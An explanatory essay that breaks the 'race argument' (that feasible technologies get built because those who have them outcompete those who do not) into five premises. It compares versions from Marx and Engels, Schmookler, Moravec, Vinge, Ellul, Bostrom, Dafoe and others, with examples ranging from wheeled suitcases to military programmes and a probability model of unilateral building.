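# The race argument: will a technology be built because some actors want it and gain power from it?

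## What the argument says and what it assumes

The race argument is a forecast that somebody will build a feasible technology once some actors want it, because those who have it gain power over those who do not and, over time, replace them. The actors can be states, companies, armies or whole societies. People make the argument in debates about weapons, industrial machinery and, in recent years, artificial intelligence, often in reply to proposals not to develop a technology.

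The race argument belongs to technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops largely independently of human choice and shapes society. Critics mostly use that label to dismiss claims, but the race argument is harder to dismiss because it relies on a mechanism, competition, and one can check whether competition operates in a given case.

### Five premises

The one-sentence version runs together five separate claims:

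1. The technology is feasible.
2. Some actor able to build it wants it.
3. Having it gives a relative advantage.
4. Competition turns that advantage into replacement.
5. Nobody can and will stop it.

A technology is feasible (premise 1) if some builder could finish it within the forecast period, using resources it has or could get. Consistency with the laws of physics is not enough. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) allows that some technologies may be physically possible but so difficult that even an endless effort would never produce them.

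Premise 2 requires a single actor that both wants the technology and is able to build it. The premise fails if fifty governments want a machine they cannot make and the only one that could make it does not care. The actor must also want the technology enough to fund it and accept the risks. Any motive will do, including profit, prestige, curiosity or fear.

Relative advantage (premise 3) is what a technology's possessor gains compared with its rivals, rather than in absolute terms. Suppose two firms each earn 100 a year. One buys a machine that raises its earnings to 110, but the benefits spill over and the other firm's earnings also rise to 110. The buyer is richer but has no relative advantage. Suppose instead that the machine costs its owner 5 and takes 20 from the rival. The owner is poorer than before but leads by 95 to 80. Only the comparison matters in competition. The economist Armen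 Alchian observed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that in business the prize goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf."

Possessors here are the groups that have the technology and use it, and non-possessors are the groups that do not. The second condition matters because, as Bostrom points out, obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. A state that has blueprints but does not use them is a non-possessor for most purposes.

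Replacement (premise 4) means that the possessors' share grows at the expense of the non-possessors. It can happen through conquest, absorption, faster growth or imitation. With imitation, the group survives and only its old way of doing things disappears. A real advantage can lead to very little replacement if it is small or arrives late, so the argument needs an estimate of its size and speed. Human cloning may be an example. In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for the automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give its users a meaningful competitive edge.

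Premise 5 is false only if some actor is both able and willing to stop the technology. A government that could ban it but would rather not does not refute the premise, and neither does a protest movement that would ban it but lacks the power. Stopping it would be a case of restraint, which means delaying, limiting or not building a technology that some actor could build and has reason to want. The restraint may come from a government, a rival, a group of states with a treaty, or the would-be builder itself, since people sometimes decline things they want.

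The race argument gets much of its force from the fact that one builder is enough to make the forecast true, so restraint works only if every actor able and willing to build the technology holds back. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies this point to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says that if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. The point is weaker when fewer actors are capable of building the technology.

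### Which conclusion needs which premises

People draw at least two conclusions from the race argument, and the conclusions do not rest on the same premises.

The conclusion that someone will build a technology needs only premises 1, 2 and 5. If the technology is feasible, some actor is able to build it and wants it enough to pay for it, and nobody can and will stop that actor, then it will be built, barring an accident or a change of mind. This reasoning applies even to a single actor with no rivals, so showing that a technology gives no edge over competitors does not show that nobody will build it.

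The critic's objection still matters, because an expected advantage over rivals is a common reason for wanting a technology and a common reason that those who could stop it decide not to. Amodei cites the economic and military value of AI, and the lack of any means of enforcement, to explain why he cannot see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop. Without an expected advantage, premises 2 and 5 may still hold, but they need other support.

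The claim that everyone will end up with the technology is stronger than the claim that it will be built. It needs the three premises above to show that the technology will be built, and relative advantage and replacement (premises 3 and 4) to show that it will spread to everyone else. "Everyone" means every actor that remains, so if the possessors conquer or absorb the rest, the conclusion is true even if no non-possessor chose the technology.

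Diffusion can lead to the same conclusion without any replacement. It is the spread of a technology from its first builders to others by sale, copying, theft or independent invention, and absolute benefits alone can drive it. People buy painkillers because they are in pain, and those who go without don't lose territory to their neighbours. A technology like that may reach almost every household on earth even though premises 3 and 4 are false of it.

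Premise 5 comes up again here, because stopping the spread of a technology is different from stopping its first builder, and an actor may fail at one but manage the other. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of its industrial machinery, but Barnett and colleagues recount that smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. Britain's failure to stop the spread is not evidence about whether anyone could have stopped the machines from being invented.

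### Selection and foresight

Premise 4 leaves open how competition does its work. There are two routes, and they call for different evidence.

One is selection, the process by which groups or practices that survive and spread better become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, without knowing that only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol were moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, although no driver would have changed route.

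Alchian's more realistic example concerns wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman, when asked, denies having adjusted his workforce. The average firm will still come to use less labour per unit of capital, because the firms that already did so have lower costs and survive more often. Alchian concluded that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary." For the race argument, this means that a society may refuse a technology for excellent reasons, never regret it, and still fall behind societies that adopt it.

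But selection can only work on what somebody tries. Alchian distinguished the chance that a practice appears at all from the chance that it survives once it has appeared. He thought the two were related, but he questioned whether a practice that would win is therefore likely to be tried. The race argument has this gap between premise 2 and premises 3 and 4. Even if actors who had the technology would win out over all the others, as premises 3 and 4 claim, it would not follow that anyone will acquire it.

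He also warned against inferring advantage from survival. Suppose two million Parisians were paired up to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A state or firm that adopted some technology and then lasted a long time may also have been lucky.

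The other route is foresight, where actors build because they expect to lose ground if they don't. They need not have lost any yet, and their expectation can be wrong. For example, two states can each spend heavily on a weapon for fear that the other will get it first, only for the weapon to turn out to be useless. The race would still have produced the technology, even though premise 3 was false throughout.

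Foresight works faster than selection, which takes effect only as the actors who refuse the technology decline. Foresight probably also matters more when there are few competitors. In Alchian's example, thousands of drivers leave Chicago, and most could run out of petrol without changing the result. There are only a handful of great powers, and they fail too rarely for selection to have much effect. But foresight also helps the opponents of the race argument. Actors who can see a race coming can also see what they would lose in it, and they may agree to hold back, which Alchian's drivers could not do.

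Imitation falls between foresight and selection. In Alchian's account, firms facing uncertainty copy whatever the visibly successful firms have in common, without knowing which part of it produced the success. This takes less insight than foresight, and it lets a firm change course before it fails.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technologies and institutions win. The theory amounts to a general defence of premise 4.

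### At some time, soon, or in the same form

"Someone will build it" has three readings, which differ greatly in strength. It can mean that somebody will build the technology eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that somebody will build it in the same form whatever anyone does.

The best-known version of the weakest claim is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. His reasoning does not depend on rivalry. Even research that nobody prioritises gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until very little effort is needed to complete it or an indirect route leads to the same capability.

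The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so the ability to cross an ocean by air would count but the airship would not. It also applies only if development efforts do not cease. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* keeps that condition but extends the claim from important basic capabilities to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult for any amount of effort, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even while research continues elsewhere. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second.

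In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago objects that claims about what will happen eventually are unfalsifiable. This seems right as a point about evidence, because however long a technology fails to appear, a believer can say it needs more time. Adding a date makes the claim testable, but also turns it into the second claim, that somebody will build the technology soon.

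The wheeled suitcase illustrates the difference between those two claims. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Humble Suitcase*, inventors patented a wheeled trunk in 1887 and a wheeled suitcase in 1945, but neither caught on. Bernard Sadow's 1970 design was the first to attract wide interest. Someone who predicted in 1945 that travellers would eventually roll their suitcases would have been right, but someone who predicted that it would happen within ten years would have been wrong.

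The wheeled suitcase was slow to catch on for reasons other than feasibility. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) cites porters, luggage carts and the notion that a man ought to carry his own bags. Manufacturers made and sold few of the early designs. Demand changed as the number of airline passengers rose from 17 million in 1949 to 172 million in 1969, by Smithsonian magazine's figures, and many of them faced long walks through large terminals. Premise 1 therefore held for decades before premise 2 did.

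A suitcase is an easy case for delay because a traveller who carried his bag was at no competitive disadvantage to one who rolled it. But luggage makers did compete with each other, and when airlines tightened their weight limits in the 2000s, practically all of them brought out lighter models to keep up. So whether a technology gives a relative advantage depends on who is being compared, and it helps to settle that before arguing about how large the advantage is.

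The suitcase is also evidence against the strongest claim, that the form is fixed. Sadow's case had small wheels and a strap for pulling it, and it was top-heavy. The pilot Robert Plath turned the bag upright and gave it a telescoping handle, and current models roll on four casters. The five premises don't determine details like these. The conclusion that a technology will take "the same form whatever anyone does" requires a further premise, either that only one design works or that competition is fierce enough to eliminate the others.

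Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, regardless of present choices. They cite independent inventions as evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago counters that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. Barnett and colleagues later concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible even when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This concession is compatible with the claim that such a technology will be built at some time, but not with a general rule that it will be built soon. It also casts doubt on the claim that the technology will be built in the same form, because regulation can change a technology's form.

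### The order of the checks

Published versions of the argument differ in which premises they state and how strong a conclusion they draw, so it helps to identify the version before testing it. The checks then follow the premises fairly closely. Who would build the technology comes early, because without a builder there is no advantage to estimate. The historical record comes last, because it is used to correct an existing forecast.

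1. Who wants the technology, and which of them could build it first? (premises 1 and 2)
2. How much would it help its possessors against their rivals, and how fast would they replace the rest? (premises 3 and 4)
3. How would it spread beyond its first builders, and could anyone slow that down? (diffusion, and premise 5 for the second time)
4. Do rivals have reason to race, or would each of them prefer that all hold back? (the foresight route, and premise 5)
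5. How often have people held back technologies like this one, and for how long? (premise 5, and the difference between "at some time" and "soon")

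## The main statements of the argument and how they differ

Writers have made versions of the race argument about steam-powered factories, iron weapons, nanotechnology and thinking machines. These versions reach similar conclusions from different premises, so a fact that refutes one may not refute another. For example, if a technology gave no advantage in war or trade, a version based on conquest would not apply to it, but Bostrom's completion conjecture, which does not mention rivals, would be unaffected.

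### Adopt it or be replaced

Marx and Engels argued in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) that the bourgeoisie, the class that owns modern industry, compels every nation to adopt its way of producing "on pain of extinction." In their account, factory owners have to keep improving their machinery to survive. Better machinery and transport make their goods cheaper, and these goods cross borders and ruin older local industries. A nation that wants to keep any industry then has to set up the new kind itself.

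Marx and Engels cover nearly all of the five premises. Feasibility (premise 1) needed no defence, because the steam engines were already running. Owners are under constant pressure to improve their machines, so somebody always wants the next one (premise 2), and prices account for premises 3 and 4. Marx and Engels also consider resistance (premise 5). The guilds, closed associations that had once monopolised production, had already lost out to manufacturers. Workers smashed machines, burned factories and destroyed imported goods, which Marx and Engels see as an attempt to restore by force a status that had vanished with the Middle Ages. In the one victory they record, English workers exploited divisions among the owners to win a law limiting the working day to ten hours. The law restricted how owners could use their machines but didn't stop anyone from installing them.

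Marx and Engels gave no date for all this. Varoufakis (2022), in an introduction to *The Communist Manifesto*, recalls that most economists, including those sympathetic to Marx, came to doubt that capitalism would spread to every country. Some argued that foreign capital was keeping the Third World underdeveloped. Varoufakis thinks the forecast was right but late, because it was borne out only when the Soviet Union collapsed. That delay of more than 140 years is compatible with "at some time" but hardly with "soon". The Soviet Union also complicates the forecast because it built a great deal of heavy industry while rejecting private ownership, so the machines spread there without the bourgeois way of organising them.

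The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, based his version of the argument on war. In the parable, several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one choose peace. The exception is ambitious and strong. It destroys one neighbour and takes the land, then conquers another and remakes it to serve the conqueror. A third tribe flees to a remote and undesirable place, and its old territory joins the empire. The rest decide to defend themselves, but to do so they must copy whatever made the aggressor strong, whether a weapon or a form of organisation. In all four cases, the aggressor's ways spread.

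Schmookler also explains why he expects such a tribe to appear. Hunter-gatherers lived on what nature supplied, which kept their bands small. Farming removed that limit, and growing societies ran into each other with no authority to keep order among them. A society that stopped at its neighbour's border had to accept deaths from scarcity, and Schmookler thinks some would surely take the neighbour's land instead. Farming also allowed societies to become much more varied, and selection needs variety. From then on, he argues, survival depended on power, which he defines as the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another. Technology is one source of power, alongside political organisation, ideology and the psychology of the people. For example, societies that made iron beat those that had only copper, and societies that rode horses beat those that had none.

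Schmookler offered this as an alternative to what he calls the common-sense theory, that societies change because people keep choosing whatever serves them best, much as a cuisine develops. In his account, a way of life can win even if it serves people badly.

The parable assumes premise 3. Schmookler writes that "no one is free to choose peace" while anyone can force the struggle for power on everybody else, but in his own example the neighbour must be "potent" as well as ambitious. If its attack fails, the other tribes can go on living much as before. Anyone who applies the parable to a particular technology therefore has to show separately that the technology would make an aggressor strong enough to force that struggle on others.

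### Objections to the parable

*Debate in the Earth First! Journal about ‘The Parable of the Tribes’* (Davis, Schmookler and Manes, 1985) ran for two years in a radical environmentalist magazine. John Davis, an editor there, admired Schmookler's book but thought biologists might say that it underrated cooperation. He also wanted to hear from people who believe that "power over" others could give way to "power with" them. Schmookler replied that he had never described biological evolution as mainly competitive. He said that competition in nature takes place within an order that keeps the whole system alive, while civilised societies have no such order above them.

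The appeal to cooperation seems weaker than it first looks. Cooperation inside a group usually makes the group stronger against outsiders, so selection for power would favour that kind of cooperation. Cooperation would have to include the potential aggressors to stop the process.

Christoph Manes, an anarchist, blamed centralised power and technological culture as a whole, and wanted a return to something like the state of nature. Schmookler answered that humanity had started there and would repeat the same history if it went back. The trouble, he said, is that not everyone is a saint. Manes would need a way to contain any community that took up the old methods again, and Schmookler complained that the anarchists had never offered one.

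The complaint Schmookler heard most often was that he diagnosed the problem without offering a way out. He thought the general remedy was clear. If societies struggle because there is no order above them, people have to create one, dispersing power as widely as they can while still preventing injustice, and placing checks on whatever power remains at the centre. He admitted that he had no detailed plan for doing this. But even the outline matters for premise 5, because on Schmookler's theory rivals cannot hold back safely *while nobody governs the relations between them*. An authority or agreement that governed those relations would remove the theory's main condition, so someone who accepts the parable can still think restraint is possible.

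### Why one country cannot stop alone

Schmookler was explaining ten thousand years of history. Several technologists used similar reasoning for a narrower purpose, to answer people who wanted research halted.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, expected intelligent machines to threaten humanity's existence, and asked why any sane person would not delay them as long as possible. He answered that societies, like organisms, are subject to evolutionary pressure, and the ones that can sustain the fastest expansion eventually dominate. He argued that if the United States halted technological development on its own, it would succumb to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind the halt would then matter about as much to the world as the opinions of a religious cult.

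Moravec was discussing a halt to technological development in general, which would make a country fall behind on every front. Giving up a single technology would lose the country only what that technology contributes, so his argument applies only if the technology matters a great deal by itself. Moravec thought intelligent machines did, because they would cost less to produce and maintain than human workers, they would work tirelessly, and large numbers of them would design better machines.

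He also considered the whole human race giving up progress, which he called an "evil and unlikely miracle." He thought this would almost certainly lead to extinction, because a stagnant culture could not cope with the deadly virus, asteroid or other disaster that would eventually arrive. This is a reason not to want a universal halt, but it isn't evidence that one couldn't happen, except to the extent that it persuades the people who could bring one about. Premise 5 depends on their will as well as their ability.

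In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec describes a different kind of replacement, in which machines carry on human culture in our place, leaving our DNA "out of a job." The people who built the machines lose too. A builder could gain on its rivals for some years, as premise 3 requires, and then lose everything along with them. Builders who expected this would have a reason to hold back that Schmookler's aggressor lacks.

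The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar case in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He argued that if only one country suppressed this research, others would take the lead.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge worded the argument most boldly, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). By the singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

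Vinge was less certain about premise 1. He mentioned philosophical arguments against machine thought, and a minority view that individual neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If that view was right, the hardware of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. But he still made a testable claim about "soon", saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

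Vinge's remark that someone else will get there first is a good reply to a ban in one country if another country is able and willing to build the technology. It is a weaker reply to a ban that every capable country has joined, because at least one of them would have to cheat, or some private group would have to succeed despite them all. Vinge's only reason for expecting this is how much the builder would gain. That may be enough, depending on what each country thinks it would lose by cheating and whether the others would notice.

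Vinge also thought competition would affect the form of the technology. Drexler had suggested keeping superhuman machines safe through built-in rules or physical confinement. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. The "same form whatever anyone does" reading requires this extra premise, but Vinge did not hold that reading consistently. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and said that people are free to set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others. He also recommended more work on using computers to amplify human intelligence, as another route to the singularity.

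### Versions that do not need a rival

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for machines and any other method that people organise for efficiency, such as office administration or propaganda. He thought that once people compare methods by efficiency alone, the most efficient one replaces older ones more or less automatically. Competition may speed this up, but Ellul's account doesn't require it. For example, a hospital with no rivals can still reorganise itself around the procedure that treats the most patients per hour.

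Matlack (2015), writing in *The New Atlantis*, traces some of the gloom in Ellul's book to the early 1950s, when the memory of world war was fresh and the nuclear arms race had begun. According to Matlack, Ellul asked whether people can really deliberate about the future when everyone treats technical advance as beyond dispute. In terms of the five premises, this concerns the will to stop a technology. Governments may have the power to stop one and still never seriously consider using it.

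But Ellul did not think this was true of every society. He held that the ancient Greeks deliberately rejected technique as an exercise in self-control. In his account, they permitted only modest techniques that met direct material needs, and nobody tried to apply scientific thought to technical problems. If he was right, a whole civilisation once limited its use of technique because of its conception of life. Schmookler would presumably ask what became of the Greeks. Their cities did lose their independence, to Macedon and later to Rome, but it would be hard to show that a shortage of machinery was the reason.

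Bostrom's completion conjecture is that if technological development continues on a broad front, people will in the long run obtain *all* of the important basic capabilities that technology could provide. In the same passage he makes the more modest claim that they will obtain *most* of them. Neither claim relies on rivalry or the worship of efficiency. Bostrom adds that one may find the underlying idea plausible without believing the conjecture is strictly true, and then look for the exceptions. The difference between the two claims matters when testing a single technology, because under the modest one that technology might be an exception.

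The claim allows for a great deal of chance. Bostrom accepts that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all, with a slow trickle of invention instead. He also argues that long-range forecasts can be safer than short-range ones, because it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. The comparison works only if she has a destination and keeps going, and the conjecture's proviso about continued effort covers the second condition. On premise 5, then, Bostrom allows that research as a whole could stop and rules out only permanent restraint on a single important capability.

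### Dafoe's conditions and implications

Marx and Engels, Schmookler and Moravec all say that competition shapes societies, but they say little about when it fails to. Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism, which he set out in 2015 in an article on technological determinism in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, is more explicit. The theory applies under three conditions:

1. Societies face military or economic competition that is intense and lasts a long time.
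2. Technology makes new arrangements possible. An arrangement here includes the machines and also the institutions and habits that go with them.
3. Some of those arrangements do better in the competition than others.

Suppose that a new kind of gun favours large armies of drilled conscripts over small forces of mounted nobles. First, states with conscript armies take land from states without them, so conscription becomes more common. Dafoe calls this differential proliferation. Second, the surviving states come to look well suited to war, which is adaptation. They have censuses to find the conscripts and tax offices to pay them, even if nobody planned the whole system with war in mind. Third, if guns keep improving in the same direction, armies and tax offices keep growing for generations, producing a historical trend. None of these implications requires that any particular ruler was farsighted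 or that any particular gun was inevitable.

Dafoe allows for vicarious selection, in which a substitute for real competition weeds out the losing options, so states do not have to perish for the process to work. A general staff can run a war game and drop the plan that loses. A firm can study a successful rival's factory and close its own older one before it goes bankrupt. Foresight and imitation, which appear in the five premises as alternatives to blind selection, thus become quicker forms of selection. This extends the theory to great powers, which seldom fail, but makes the result depend on how good the substitute is. A war game based on wrong assumptions will select the wrong army, and it may be decades before a real war corrects the mistake.

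Many historians and sociologists of technology are constructivists, who explain a technology by the choices of the social groups around it. When they study a case closely, they find accidents, personal rivalries and rejected alternatives, and they conclude that the outcome could easily have been different. Dafoe answers that both sides can be right because they study technology at different scales. A historian who studies how one army chose its rifle may find that a feud between two officials decided the choice. Someone who compares all the armies of the period over a century may find that every one that survived had a rifle of some kind. Competition therefore explains why the army had a rifle, even though the feud determined which one it had and when it got it.

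The answer is persuasive where the three conditions hold, but it doesn't show that a close study always misses a larger pattern. Where competition is weak, as it was for Japan during the long period when it made little use of firearms, local choices can persist and even accumulate. Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a more general theory in which selection among possible arrangements need not come from war or trade. Constructivist accounts can then be special cases too, as when ideas about manliness helped delay the wheeled suitcase.

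Dafoe also warns that theories like his invite explanations that nobody could prove wrong. People can find an advantage in whatever survived, crediting size if large states last and nimbleness if small ones do. But the survivors may only have been lucky, like Alchian's coin-tossers. To avoid such explanations, researchers have to say in advance which arrangement should win and how strong the competition is, then check whether the arrangement spread just as fast where competition was weak. If it did, competition was probably not the cause.

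### Quick, overwhelming advantages

Barnett and colleagues begin with a broad claim, that hard physical constraints and economic incentives have to a first approximation already fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than to a ship's captain, since barriers can slow the water but not keep it from the valley floor. By the end of the general part of the essay, they make a narrower claim, that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail, though they may delay it, when the technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages to those who adopt it. They then apply this claim to the full automation of work.

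The narrower thesis is easier to defend, and it deals with some obvious counterexamples. Opponents of nuclear power have come close to ending it in the United States, but Barnett and colleagues point out that coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do much the same job at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are far more powerful than any conventional alternative, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Premise 3 therefore depends on a technology's advantage over the best available substitute, so even an enormously useful technology can be easy to give up. Barnett and colleagues also use the narrower thesis to set human cloning aside, since its advantages would come so slowly.

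Their evidence falls into two groups, and neither quite supports the thesis. The first is evidence of convergence. Besides independent inventions, they point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who after more than 10,000 years of separate development both had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency and standing armies. This is good evidence that similar problems tend to produce similar solutions. But the two societies could not have been racing each other before they met, so the resemblance does not show that rivalry between them drove these developments, or that either would have failed if it had tried to hold back.

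The other group is made up of failed controls. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not curb the growth of Protestantism. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read protected messages. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. In both cases, as with Britain's ban on exporting machinery, the technology already existed when the authorities tried to control it, so the failures are evidence about stopping a technology from spreading more than about stopping it from being built.

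Dafoe's warning also applies to Barnett and colleagues' thesis. If people decide whether an advantage was "overwhelming" by looking at whether restraint collapsed, no case could count against the thesis. It becomes testable only if someone estimates the size and speed of the advantage without looking at what happened next.

### The versions compared

In the table, "asserts" means that the writer states the premise and gives some reason for it. "Assumes" means that the writer takes the premise for granted, though the conclusion needs it. "Omits" means that that version of the argument does not rely on the premise. "Condition" means that the writer limits the argument to cases where the premise is true.

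| Version | 1. Feasible | 2. An able builder wants it | 3. Relative advantage | 4. Replacement | 5. Nobody can and will stop it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels | Assumes | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Every nation adopts modern industry; no date |
| Schmookler | Assumes | Asserts | Assumes | Asserts | Asserts, while no order exists above societies | The ways of power spread everywhere, gradually |
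| Moravec | Asserts | Assumes | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts for one country, assumes for all | A country that halts alone loses |
| Vinge | Asserts, with doubts | Assumes | Asserts | Omits | Asserts | Somebody builds it, probably by 2030 |
| Ellul | Assumes | Assumes | Omits | Asserts, through efficiency | Asserts for modern societies, denies for Greece | Efficient methods take over every field |
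| Bostrom | Asserts, given enough effort | Assumes | Omits | Omits | Asserts, unless research in general ceases | Humanity obtains the capability at some time |
| Dafoe | Condition | Assumes | Condition | Asserts, if the conditions hold | Assumes | Long-run trends towards whatever wins |
| Barnett and colleagues | Assumes | Asserts | Condition: quick and overwhelming | Assumes | Asserts, but allows delay | Somebody builds it eventually |

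## Finding out who wants the technology and who could build it first

Five of the eight versions in the table assume that some actor both wants the technology and can build it. Anyone judging a particular technology has to check this, first by listing the actors who could finish it within the forecast period, and then by estimating how much each of them wants it. That depends on what they believe it would do for them, whether or not they are right.

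### Listing the actors who could build it

Building a technology takes money, skills, materials and time, and sometimes a secret that few people know. The scarcest of these usually determines how many actors could build it. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device much like the transistor that Bell Labs tried to patent in 1948. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, judges that almost certainly nobody could have built a working one with the materials of the 1920s.

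Skill is harder to judge in advance. Potter also recounts that several groups tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, which was the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. A forecaster at the time would have had trouble picking them out from the other groups.

The list of actors who could build the technology also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. An actor ten years behind the leader belongs on the list for a thirty-year forecast but not for a five-year one, and falling costs tend to add actors over time. The actor most likely to finish first is the one that will get the technology's scarcest input soonest, which may not be the richest actor or the one that wants the technology most.

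Secrecy can make a list of actors misleading, because actors hide their projects and because a secret may be easier to work out than its keepers suppose. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew its mechanism, and all four had kept quiet. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Journalists therefore belonged on a list of those able to reveal the design, but not on a list of those able to build the bomb, which also requires plutonium or enriched uranium.

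### What builders gain and what they expect to gain

Actors decide whether to pay for a technology based on the benefit they expect from it, even when they are wrong. Premise 2 therefore depends on the expected benefit, while premise 3 depends on the actual benefit.

Actors who want a technology may be unable to build a version that is practical to use. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes cases in which American officials expected too much. One is the railgun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. A programme officer called it a revolutionary leap in naval guns. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021, because the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly and ships could not supply enough power. Another is the Airborne Laser,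 a converted Boeing 747 that was supposed to shoot down missiles just after launch. A former secretary of the air force thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The programme ended in 2011. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, explained that it would have needed a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy air space.

In both cases an able, wealthy actor wanted the technology and paid for it for years, but ended up without a usable weapon. Heavy spending is good evidence for premise 2 and much weaker evidence for premises 1 and 3.

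In the early 1970s, American officials expected to lead for a generation in MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can strike separate targets. MIRVs worked as designed, but the Soviet Union soon had its own, on larger missiles that carried more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. Lin calls the American officials' mistake the fallacy of the last move, the physicist Herbert York's term for the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. The mistake probably helped get MIRVs built.

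Lin gives several reasons for the optimism. People demand much less evidence for what they want to believe than for what they don't. Military culture favours a "can-do" attitude. Programme managers compete for money, so they have reason to play down problems. A service may also want a weapon partly to keep the budget away from another service. This rivalry between services can satisfy premise 2 even if no foreign country is interested in the weapon.

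Public praise from the people running a project is therefore weak evidence of what they believe. It is stronger evidence if an actor keeps funding the project after a failed test, or gives up something else it values to protect the project. Lin recommends independent technical reviews and fixed points at which a programme must show results or stop. Actors with such checks should hold more accurate beliefs and drop bad projects sooner, so a forecaster can give their continued interest more weight.

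Lin chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, and nearly all are American, so we can't tell from them how often military optimism turns out to be wrong. He also describes the opposite mistake: in 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it. Almost every American military vehicle and aircraft now relies on it. Lin endorses Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If that is right, actors will tend to be too eager for technologies with an obvious early use and not eager enough for those whose best uses nobody has thought of yet.

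### The chance that at least one of them builds

Suppose that *n* actors could build a technology and each has a probability *p* of deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them decline is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one builds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 10%, this comes to 27% for three actors and 65% for ten. So a technology can be more likely than not to be built even if each capable actor will probably turn it down.

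Actors differ in how likely they are to build the technology, so we estimate the chance that none of them builds it by multiplying their separate chances of declining. If one actor has a 60% chance of building it and nine others have a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one builds it is about 63%. In this case, studying the most likely builder is a more useful way to spend time than adding more actors to the list.

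Whether the actors decide independently matters even more. If ten governments all follow the recommendation of the same feasibility study, and there is a 10% chance that the study is favourable, the chance that at least one of them builds is also 10%. It would be the same for any number of governments. Most cases fall between this and full independence. For example, there might be a 20% chance that the technology comes to look promising. If it does, each government independently has a 50% chance of building it, and if it doesn't, none of them builds it. Each government then has a 10% chance of building overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 20%.

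The total can also be higher than the formula gives. If ten firms each have a 10% chance of entering a market, and each enters only when the other nine stay out, it could be certain that one will enter. The estimate therefore depends on why each actor would decline. Another actor adds little to the risk if the same obvious danger deters them all, but adds more if they would decline for separate reasons, such as one being short of money this year and another having a cautious minister.

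Bostrom and colleagues apply the same formula to actors who want only what is best for everyone. In their model, each of several agents estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. An initiative with a negative true value therefore happens if at least one agent mistakenly estimates its value as positive. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

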